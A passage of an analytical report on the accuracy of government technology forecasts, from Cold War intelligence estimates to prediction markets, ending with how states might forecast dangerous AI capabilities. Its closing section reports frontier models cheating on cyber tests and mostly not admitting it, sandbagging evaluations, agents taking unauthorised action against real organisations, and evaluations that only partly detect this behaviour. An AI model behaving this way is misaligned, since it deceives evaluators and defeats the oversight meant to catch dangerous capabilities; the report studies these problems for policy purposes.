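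Some CIA analysts had done better, writing in June 1988 that there was "a good chance" that Gorbachev would make unilateral defence cuts by the end of the decade. In the agreed estimate that November, the agencies dismissed the idea, except for possible political gestures. A median can hide a correct minority in the same way, as it probably did in Japan's forecast for cloned livestock. Suppose that two of twenty experts give a technology an 80 per cent chance of arriving within two years, and the other eighteen give it 2 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, but the average is nearly 10, which is high enough to prompt a reader to look into the minority view. But averaging also gives weight to minorities that are wrong, as most small ones are. The Air Force dissented for about thirty years, insisting that the Soviet Union sought decisive superiority, but Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet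 leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war.

A large survey casts doubt on the idea that officials are generally reluctant to foresee change. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Their errors were larger when they believed a statement than when they doubted it, and the study suggests that this could lead officials to overrate the chance of change. The survey measured quick answers, not finished estimates, and Canadian intelligence analysts have proved underconfident in their real work. But the results may be compatible with the Gorbachev case, because people can overrate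 a change they are asked about and still overlook one that nobody has raised.

Fashion affects which questions people raise, so we should expect forecasts to omit quiet fields shortly before they take off. Japan's 2010 survey, which had no AI topics, is the clearest case. Intelligence agencies have fashions too. According to Steury, the CIA office responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to Soviet atomic energy. The office was busy with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections, which were serious matters, and no agency can cover everything. Fashion can also be a useful guide, since researchers often crowd into a field because it is making progress.

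### Secrecy

Secrecy limits who can check a forecast and delays the evidence that would correct it, so errors about secret subjects should last for years. The agencies overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles from 1977 to 1980 and did not realise it until 1983. They also believed that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year from 1976, and CIA analysts did not find until 1982 that the rate had been about 2 per cent.

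Secrecy also narrows the range of people who work on a problem. Many of the CIA's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers from the wartime bomb project, and Steury suggests they may have trusted geological data too much and reports from secret sources too little. But admitting outsiders does not guarantee a better forecast. The outsiders on Team B had access to the same secret data as the official estimators, and Garthoff judges that virtually all of their criticisms were wrong. At a conference on the CIA's record, the political scientist Steven Rosen defended the exercise for making analysts confront views they disliked.

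### Optimism about one's own programmes

Governments that expect too much of a rival's weapons often expect too much of their own. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026, Texas National Security Review) describes several causes. One is the planning fallacy, in which people estimate from the best case and ignore how long similar projects took. Another is strategic misrepresentation, in which managers deliberately promise too much to keep their programmes funded. A third is the military's "can-do" culture, which makes it hard to dwell on problems. All of these would lead us to expect a country's own programmes to arrive late or never.

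Missile defence is one of Lin's examples. In 1966 the US Army secretary, Stanley Resor, told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X system. The one site that the United States built, under a later version of the programme, opened in 1975 and closed within months. The Navy's rail gun, which fired projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, wore out its barrels and needed more power than ships could easily supply. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

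Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager believes his own forecast. This matters because figures on how long past projects took can correct an honest planner's forecast but will not change the forecast of a manager who already knows the date is false.

Optimism about one's own weapon can also lead to pessimism about a rival's ability to copy it. Lin discusses the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one innovation will bring a lasting advantage. In 1971 Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, described separately aimed warheads as the last frontier of the American advantage in nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union had them in service by 1975. In 1969, when he wanted money for missile defence, Laird had warned Congress that the Soviet Union already had them or soon would. He may simply have changed his mind, since by about 1970 the agencies agreed that the missile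 he had warned about did not carry them. But both forecasts suited the policy he was defending at the time.

Lin chose technologies that people had called revolutionary, and many of the statements he quotes come from contractors or are undated, so his examples do not show how often American programmes disappoint. The Human Genome Project, for instance, met its working target early. He also relies on Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law has no set length for either period, so almost any history can be made to fit it. GPS does fit the second half. In 1977 government auditors complained that its users had not formally shown a need for it, and now nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft depends on it.

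Official forecasts of AI have not followed the pattern of short-run optimism. Since 2016, they have mostly predicted that its abilities would arrive later than they did. Lin treats AI separately because developers can change software faster and more cheaply than hardware, but he finds mixed results in military use. One program for recognising missiles worked about a quarter of the time when the viewing angle changed, and its wrong answers had confidence scores of 90 per cent.

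### Bias, or something simpler?

The errors may have simpler explanations. Hindsight makes the evidence for what happened look clearer than it was at the time. In early 1947, for example, the CIA learned that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

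Hindsight does not explain this mistake. That June, two years before the Soviet test, the analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to indicate two reactors for making plutonium, but they set the idea aside because they did not believe the Soviet Union had enough ore. Hindsight does affect which reports people remember, though. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, written in mid-1948, reported that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" the previous summer, which was a reason to expect a later date.

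Lack of information explains part of the error. Western analysts had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was already mining uranium in the Urals. But British intelligence, which also thought uranium was the main obstacle, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, two and a half years closer to the actual date than the American forecast. The two forecasts differed more because of judgement than because one side had facts the other lacked.

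The third explanation is that people study famous failures and forget the successes. Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist writing in Good Authority, compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He found that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while those of the two German states were wrong about half the time. He notes that official inquiries expose the failures and not the usual level of competence. This is strong evidence that famous cases make the agencies look worse than they are. The American and British success rate probably overstates their skill, though, because it is often easy to judge that a country without a nuclear programme still has none.

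Selection cannot explain why the errors lean in one direction within a subject. Bollfrass found that since the 1960s underestimates of nuclear programmes had been ten times as common as overestimates. Garthoff reports the opposite for Soviet strategic weapons from 1974 to 1986, when the agencies expected 10 of 17 new or modernised systems too early and only one too late. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, eleven errors would split at least this unevenly about one time in 85. The true chance is higher, because a single cause, such as slower Soviet spending, could have delayed many systems at once.

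These two sets of errors fit biases that depend on the subject, and are strong evidence against a general bias towards alarm or complacency. When a government hides a nuclear programme, analysts see little of it and underestimate it. Analysts knew that the Soviet Union was modernising its missiles, but they assumed that every programme would go to plan, so they overestimated the modernisation.

The best evidence that institutions keep errors going is that the overestimates of Soviet forces continued after CIA analysts noticed them. The analysts realised in 1982 that the totals were too high, but could not tell which programmes' forecasts to cut. By 1986 they had a method that used thousands of simulations to allow for the uncertainty. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate, but the proposal was rejected, and the forecasts were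 still too high in 1988. By then the agencies had the information but no way to make an agreed estimate reflect it.

### Three ways to miss a breakthrough

Forecasters missed some breakthroughs because the topics were never on their lists. The US Army's 1992 forecast left out the World Wide Web, and American analysts did not expect Iraq to use electromagnetic uranium enrichment, a method the United States had abandoned. More accurate dates would not have helped in either case. The remedy is to search more widely for topics and, after each forecast period, to record what the list left out. Agencies could also keep a list of abandoned methods and why each was abandoned. Electromagnetic enrichment was inefficient, but that mattered less to a government that wanted a few bombs in secret than to one that wanted thousands. Longer lists, however, leave experts less time for each topic.

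Forecasters listed other breakthroughs, such as the Soviet bomb, cloned livestock and China's stealth fighter, but gave dates that were too late. To reduce such errors, they need to publish the range of opinion, including the earliest dates, and decide in advance what evidence would lead them to move a date earlier. For example, a rule to give a finished test tower more weight than a guess about fuel would have led analysts to the right year for China's first bomb.

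Sometimes a forecast is good but nobody acts on it. Bollfrass cites North Korea's long-range missiles as an example, since American agencies had warned for decades that they would be able to reach the American mainland by about 2018. A more accurate forecast would have changed little. Such a warning needs an official responsible for responding to it and an agreed action to take by a certain date. Even then, the official may reasonably decide to do nothing, as Eisenhower did when he knew that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first.

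It is also easy to blame officials for ignoring a warning that came true and to forget similar warnings that did not. A government that acted equally on the 1999 forecasts of North Korean and Iranian ICBMs would have been right about only one.

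## Which changes to forecasting practice have improved accuracy?

The best evidence is for training forecasters, putting them in teams and combining their answers with a formula. American researchers tested these methods between 2011 and 2015, and all of them improved accuracy, but mostly on political questions that were settled within about a year. Agencies have also tried reviewing their old estimates, inviting rival teams and writing down numerical probabilities. These may help too, but hardly anyone has measured accuracy before and after agencies adopted them.

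### Reviewing old estimates

In the early 1950s the American agencies began writing "post-mortems" on important estimates, in which they listed the information they had lacked but did not assess whether the estimates were right. In April 1955 the agencies agreed to review each estimate after six months to a year and compare it with events. Sherman Kent and his deputy Abbot Smith led this work, and by mid-1962 the agencies had completed about 150 of these "validity studies".

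Most of the studies found the main conclusions sound, but some openly reported errors. In 1956 the agencies had estimated a slightly better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. A year later the reviewers judged this wrong, partly because the agencies had overestimated France's willingness to face the situation. In 1958 Smith reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union and found three truly serious errors. The agencies had not foreseen the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the 1956 upheavals in Eastern Europe, or the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. Smith thought the worst errors came from a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change. He was probably right, but his finding did not prevent the agencies from making the same mistake about Gorbachev thirty years later.

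The reviewers were more lenient about technology. In 1959 they found that an estimate of Soviet science had missed some specific developments, but excused this by saying that intelligence agencies do not expect to predict such things. They also had too little evidence to judge the early missile estimates. The agencies wrote more validity studies in 1957 than in any other year, yet that December they forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within a few years. A review six or twelve months later could not have caught an error in a forecast for 1961.

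The studies gave no scores, and historians have not found a common standard for what counted as valid, so nobody can tell whether accuracy rose. Kent later wrote that his office was dismayed that it had not done a more convincing job, and relieved when the programme gradually ended. The evidence for the older post-mortems is better, because the one on the 1958 proliferation estimate came just before the improvement that Miller measured.

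Later attempts had similar trouble. In the 1970s the agencies scored their political estimates for a year, but half of the forecast events were never resolved. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now reviews the accuracy of key judgements every year. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has compared that agency's results to fielding percentages in baseball, which are usually above 95 per cent. Without the list of judgements, outsiders cannot tell how many of them were easy.

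The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes reviews of its past projections. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that EIA projected too little shale gas, oil, wind and solar power, and too much coal. In some years, gas production was higher than in a scenario designed to show unusually large supplies. New drilling methods and falling costs explain much of the error, but part of the error on wind and solar arose because EIA's main projection assumes that current laws will not change. It therefore lets tax credits expire on schedule, although Congress extended those for wind and solar several times.

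The EIA therefore knows that assuming current law will continue causes some of its errors. It has kept the assumption, presumably because a projection under current law shows Congress what a new law would change. The projections are conditional on that assumption, and in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) the agency's head calls them "not a set of predictions". That is fair, but anyone who reads the main projection as the likely future will expect too little renewable power.

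The reviews have also become less regular. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015) described them as yearly, and the 2018 edition described them as a companion to every second outlook. After the September 2022 edition, the next took three and a half years, and the agency has set no date for another. But the 2026 edition came with data on most of the scenarios since 2005, so outsiders can now score the forecasts themselves.

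### A rival team

Team B, the outside group that challenged the CIA's estimates in 1976, had three panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the panel on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that the official estimates understated Soviet ambitions. No panel was assigned to argue that the estimates were too alarming.

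Accounts differ on how the exercise affected that year's estimate. In December 1976 The New York Times reported that Team B had influenced the new estimate, which was more sombre than earlier ones. George Bush, then the CIA's director, told the estimate's recipients that this was false. The panel wrote that the estimates had already taken a more realistic view of the Soviet build-up in the previous two years, so the new one might have been more sombre even without the exercise.

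Most of the panel's claims cannot be scored because it set out to describe Soviet leaders' aims, not their chances of success. It dated only one warning, of a possible threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan shortly before that period, but it did not gain the usable nuclear superiority that the panel feared, and its military spending was growing much more slowly than American analysts then believed.

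The panel criticized the agencies for assessing each Soviet weapon separately and so missing the combined effect. The agencies did have this habit, but over the next decade it made their forecasts too high, not too low as the panel had thought.

Team B is therefore poor evidence on whether competition between teams improves forecasts. A fair test would need teams arguing both sides and precise questions whose answers were scored afterwards. The Rumsfeld Commission of 1998, which followed complaints that the missile estimates understated the threat, did not meet these conditions either.

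### Numbers instead of words

Mandel and Barnes did not test whether using numbers makes analysts more accurate, because they had no comparison group of analysts who used only words. Their 15 Canadian analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa, chose from nine probabilities ranging from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The analysts used these numbers only in internal drafts, and ministers never saw them.

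About 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 per cent. The analysts' main fault was that they were too cautious, since events they called likely happened more often than the probabilities they assigned. They were most cautious about hard questions and those most important to policy.

A consistent bias of this kind is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes replaced each analyst's probability, *f*, with *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*), which moves the forecast away from 50 per cent when *a* is greater than 1. With *a* at 2.2, a forecast of 75 per cent becomes 92 per cent. This adjustment reduced the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events occurred from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

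They chose 2.2 because it fitted these same forecasts best, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They warned other agencies not to copy the figure. They also tried rounding the results to the unit's own scale, which turned a probability of 9 out of 10 into certainty. That seems unwise, because a forecast made with certainty gets the worst possible Brier score if it is wrong.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities that could be coded. The coded forecasts were also well calibrated but too cautious, which suggests that the analysts' skill did not depend on writing numbers. The main reason to use numbers here is that they let an agency measure and correct its errors.

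Other evidence suggests that numbers do make forecasts more accurate. Researchers rounded almost 890,000 numerical forecasts from an American tournament to the ranges that common probability phrases cover, including the phrases that American agencies recommend. Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate.

### The forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for that tournament. From 2011 to 2015, five teams from universities and industry competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political, economic and military events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. According to a quotation in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group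 by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second.

The project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, so its results are stronger evidence than the agencies' own records. About an hour of training made forecasters roughly a tenth more accurate. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Ordinary forecasters who worked in teams were about 10 per cent more accurate than the crowd. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), an analysis of more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events, found that the same people tended to do well over time, so an organisation can find good forecasters by tracking their accuracy.

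The project also used a formula to combine individual answers. It took each person's latest probability, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 100 per cent, much as Mandel and Barnes did with their analysts' forecasts. The last step makes sense for a group because if ten people each know a different fact that makes an event likely, and each says 70 per cent, their combined knowledge justifies a figure well above 70.

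The tournament became famous for a different result. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, say that the comparison usually cited covered 139 questions, fewer than a fifth of which had closed when Ignatius wrote. On the 139 questions, the project's best formula was 34.7 per cent more accurate than a prediction market that the agencies ran on their classified network.

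Most of the 34.7 per cent probably measures the advantage of a good formula over a thinly traded market, so it does not show that the outsiders were better forecasters than the analysts. The consultancy Arb found in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that outsiders trading in their own market did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A simple average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers also picked the best formula after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 per cent of it. It is still surprising that outsiders matched the analysts without secret information, but analysts could trade on questions far from their specialities, where their access may have been little help.

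### A market against written reports

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share that pays 100 points and costs 60 implies a probability of 60 per cent. Stastny and Lehner (2018) tested traditional analysis against the agencies' market by posting 99 questions drawn from 41 intelligence reports. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities implied. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and those inferred from the reports by 42.

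Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* and doubted that the readers could separate a report's judgement from their own. They had written down their own forecasts just before reading, and these correlated strongly with the probabilities they then found in the reports.

| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
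|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Individual readers were as accurate as the market, and slightly more accurate once they had read the reports, though that difference could be chance. The reports may have scored badly only because it is hard to turn a page of prose into one number. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirms nor rules out an advantage for the market, and the figures support his conclusion.

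The study suggests that reports are useful for more than their forecasts. In 37 cases readers moved their forecast in the opposite direction from the one they thought the report implied, and 32 of these changes made the forecast more accurate. The questions were also hard for everyone. Only four of the 15 events that the market rated at around 70 per cent happened.

### Does any of this work for technology?

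Few of these questions concerned technology. The tournament dealt mainly with politics and the economy, and the 99 market questions came from reports on more than 30 regions. Most of the forecasts were for a year ahead or less, whereas the official forecasts of weapons and computers were often for five to twenty years ahead.

IARPA ran a separate programme for science and technology, called ForeST. Its main product was SciCast, a public prediction market managed by George Mason University. Participants could link related questions, so that news about a battery, for example, would also change the forecast for electric cars. Researchers also looked for new questions in scientific papers and patents, which IARPA described as one of the programme's aims. This search is one of the few practical attempts to find technologies that a panel would leave out.

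IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that the SciCast prediction market drew more than 10,000 scientists and engineers, asked over 700 questions, and was up to 40 per cent more accurate than its benchmarks, though that figure is its best result rather than its typical one. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the market closed after losing its main IARPA funding and had not reopened by January 2016. It had been open to the public for less than two years, which was too short to test long-range forecasts.

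A private tournament in 2022 is better evidence on whether good political forecasters can predict technology. Its organisers asked 169 people, some "superforecasters" with excellent records and others experts in the subject, about long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both did much better than educated members of the public.

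Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts had assigned an average probability of 30 per cent to the scores that AI models later reached on three standard tests, while superforecasters had assigned 12 per cent. Both groups also expected climate technology to improve faster than it did. Three related tests are a small sample, but the results suggest that general forecasting skill is not enough when a field is changing quickly.

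### A forecast that is always open

In 2010, the National Research Council proposed that the government run a "persistent" forecasting system, updated whenever new information arrived, instead of commissioning a new study every few years. The system would draw on people in many countries and languages and publish the signs that a technology was getting close.

The committee compared its ideal with three existing systems, none of which met all the requirements. Delta Scan, a British government project, consulted more than 250 experts about the next fifty years, but could update its forecasts only by repeating the whole exercise. TechCast, an American site, revised its forecasts with each expert's answer but did not publish signs to watch for. In X2, run by the Institute for the Future in California, 235 invited experts and their colleagues produced 262 forecasts, but too few people rated each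 one to give meaningful probabilities.

The committee assessed the systems by their features, not by whether their forecasts had come true. One Delta Scan forecast shows why that matters. Delta Scan predicted that consumers as well as companies would widely use radio identification tags by 2015, and that mislaid objects would become a thing of the past. Shops and warehouses did adopt the tags, but consumers did not start attaching trackers to their keys in large numbers until later, and most of those trackers use Bluetooth.

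The committee published a second report that year on how to build a first version, but no government seems to have built the full system. SciCast came closest, since its prices changed continuously and some of its questions came from the scientific literature. AI models could now do much of the updating. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters, though Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions what the institute's test measures.

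### Who uses the forecasts?

The agencies' own prediction market closed in 2020, after people had made about 190,000 forecasts on it, with about 4,300 taking part. The National Intelligence Council had agreed to run it but handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought operating a finished system was not their job.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 current and former officials to find out why. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market. None knew of a report that had used forecasts from polls like those in the tournament, although the agencies had circulated the tournament's training module.

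Sixty per cent of interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear that a crowd's forecasts would devalue their expertise. Fifty-six per cent said decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and 48 per cent thought people did not know how accurate the platforms were. Only 8 per cent mentioned that the platforms were hard to use. These shares are rough, because the researchers inferred them from answers about how to make such programmes last, and most interviewees had connections to forecasting projects. Still, they suggest that better software would not have saved the market.

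Officials may also have had good reasons to ignore it, because a precise question, such as whether a clash will kill 100 people by 1 January, can be too narrow to help them decide what to do about the conflict. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, studied how the agencies could adopt forecasting platforms without later returning to their old practices. It examined, among other things, who writes the questions, which office runs the platform and whether probabilities should become part of normal analysis.

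Britain opened an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, and within about a year 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had used it. In the United States, Georgetown University started a public platform in 2020 for forecasts about technology and security. It later became INFER, and RAND was running it by 2025. Neither platform has a public count of the reports or decisions that used its forecasts, so the best evidence on whether officials use such forecasts is still the interviews about the earlier market that closed.

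## How should a state forecast dangerous AI capabilities?

A state should test the models that exist, forecast only a year or so beyond them, and base its safeguards on test results more than on predicted dates. Analysts of Soviet missiles could not test what they were forecasting. But AI tests go out of date within months and cover only the models that companies hand over, and a high score does not show how much harm a model would do in the real world.

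### What has changed since the missile estimates

American analysts in the 1950s had no Soviet missile to examine. Today private companies build most of the leading AI models, and a government can ask for access to one and see what it does.

However, testing gives little warning, whereas satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites gave a year or two's notice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. When AISI published its results on 1 December, the public already had the model, though with safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test.

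A forecast of AI may also trigger a rule. A forecast that a company's next model will be dangerous may delay its release, which gives the people who know most about the model a reason to play down the danger. By contrast, high estimates of Soviet bombers led Americans to spend money but placed no duty on the Soviet Union.

Foreign governments still don't have to hand over their models, and a secret military model could be as hard to find as Iraq's enrichment programme. Officials can use public models as a partial substitute. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model passes a test, officials can therefore expect a model that anyone can download to pass it about half a year later. They can't use this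 gap to forecast what a rival's secret model can do.

Officials also still face unequal blame for their mistakes. An official who clears a model that criminals then use can expect an inquiry, while one who delays a harmless model mainly hears complaints from its maker.

### What governments had built by late 2026

Britain publishes the most on dangerous AI capabilities. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) dates AISI's first trends report to 18 December 2025. The report drew on tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years, and the table gives some of its results.

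| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Success at simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

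The best-known figure is the doubling time for cyber tasks, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The doubling time is how long that length takes to double. The December report gave an upper limit of eight months, and AISI lowered the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026.

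The estimate is uncertain. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, but that check excludes the two newest models, which beat the trend.

AISI says that its curve "is not a future prediction", but officials planning for next year will be tempted to use it as one. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI estimates could do 16-minute tasks with an 80 per cent success rate. Eight-hour tasks are 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. Models would reach them at the end of 2028 if task length doubled every eight months, or in August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. By May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks every time, about two and a half years before the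 first date and fifteen months before the second. A different starting model would shift these dates, and six tasks is a small sample, but the trend clearly gave too late a date.

The American system is more secretive. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials must develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security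 Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order rules out compulsory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system will have gaps if companies decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. Officials created one gap immediately by exempting open-weight models, though *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that they were considering including them. The administration has not published the framework, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that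 the public did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The order does not ask for forecasts, so the government may learn what a model can do about a month before its release without having estimated what the next one will do.

The European Union asks companies to make the forecasts. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with EU law. Those that sign the safety chapter sort risks into tiers and estimate when they will build a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The code requires companies to publish at most a summary of their safety plans, so outsiders may never be able to score the estimates. The EU's AI Office could score them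 by comparing each estimate with the date when a model passed the tier. The European Commission can also test some models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

American intelligence agencies have not published a National Intelligence Estimate on when AI will become dangerous, though they may have written one. The nearest public equivalent is the forecast to 2028 that Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, published in November 2026.

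### Why a test score is weak evidence about the future

Some test scores are too high because models cheat. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI examined had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model that gets the answer through a shortcut in the test has not shown that it could break into a real network.

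Scores that are too low are more dangerous than scores that are too high, because officials may take them as reassurance. A model's score depends heavily on the software around it, which gives it tools and divides up its work. AISI spent two weeks improving this software for one model and raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without a limit the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. The limit makes models comparable, but the resulting scores understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

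A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score cannot prove that the model is safe. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. When AISI told models to underperform on dangerous tasks, even models several generations behind the best could do so subtly. AISI has tried to detect sandbagging by reading models' written reasoning and looking for signs in their internal activity, but both methods were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. It is harder to know how often models underperform without being told to, because a model that did it well would leave little trace.

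Tests also become outdated quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, the first time AISI tested the model on it. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once models pass a test nearly every time, forecasters can no longer use it to measure how fast the models are improving, even though they most need to know at that point.

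The last step, from a test score to real harm, is the hardest to measure. In one AISI study, people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. An attacker with a workable plan would still need materials, laboratory skill and a motive to produce the virus.

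More realistic tests create new risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that its staff ran 122 times with internet access and some safety filters turned off. In ten of those runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### When is a forecast strong enough to act on?

Suppose a government could order hospitals and power companies to strengthen their computer defences during 2027, ahead of schedule. If no AI capable of a serious attack becomes widely available that year, the rush wastes £200 million (*C*). If one does and the defences are not ready, the extra damage is £1.8 billion (*L*). The probability that such an AI becomes widely available in 2027 is *p*.

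Waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and acting early has one of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The two are equal when *p* is *C*/(*C* + *L*), which here is 200/2,000, or 10 per cent. The government should act if the probability is higher. (The rule for replacing encryption was slightly different because it counted the cost of acting early whether or not the danger came. It would give a threshold of 11 per cent.)

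Suppose officials' median forecast for the arrival of dangerous AI is the end of 2029, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes by the end of 2027. If their forecast is two years too late, the correct median is the end of 2027, so the chance that it comes by then is 50 per cent.

| Chance by the end of 2027 | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £190 million | £90 million | Wait |
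| 50% | £100 million | £900 million | Act |

Officials who trust the late forecast will wait, which is expected to cost £800 million more than acting. If they instead act on a forecast that is two years too early, they lose only £100 million. A two-year error is realistic, since the eight-month trend was wrong by more than that.

Timing errors do not always matter, though. If the early upgrade wasted only £20 million, the threshold would be about 1 per cent and the government should upgrade early under either forecast. If it wasted £1.8 billion and prevented £200 million of damage, the threshold would be 90 per cent and the government should wait under either. A state can therefore take cheap precautions now, such as keeping backups of important systems, and save its forecasting effort for decisions that an error of a year or two would change.

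The threshold for acting already accounts for the greater harm of acting late. A forecaster who fears blame and reports 15 per cent while believing the probability is 5 per cent counts that harm twice, as happened in many of the Cold War estimates, and the government acts when it should have waited.

Under the rule, an imperfect forecast can also lead to a good decision. In May 2025 the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027, which means a 25 to 35 per cent chance on its scale. With these costs, a government should have acted at once.

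### Designing the forecast

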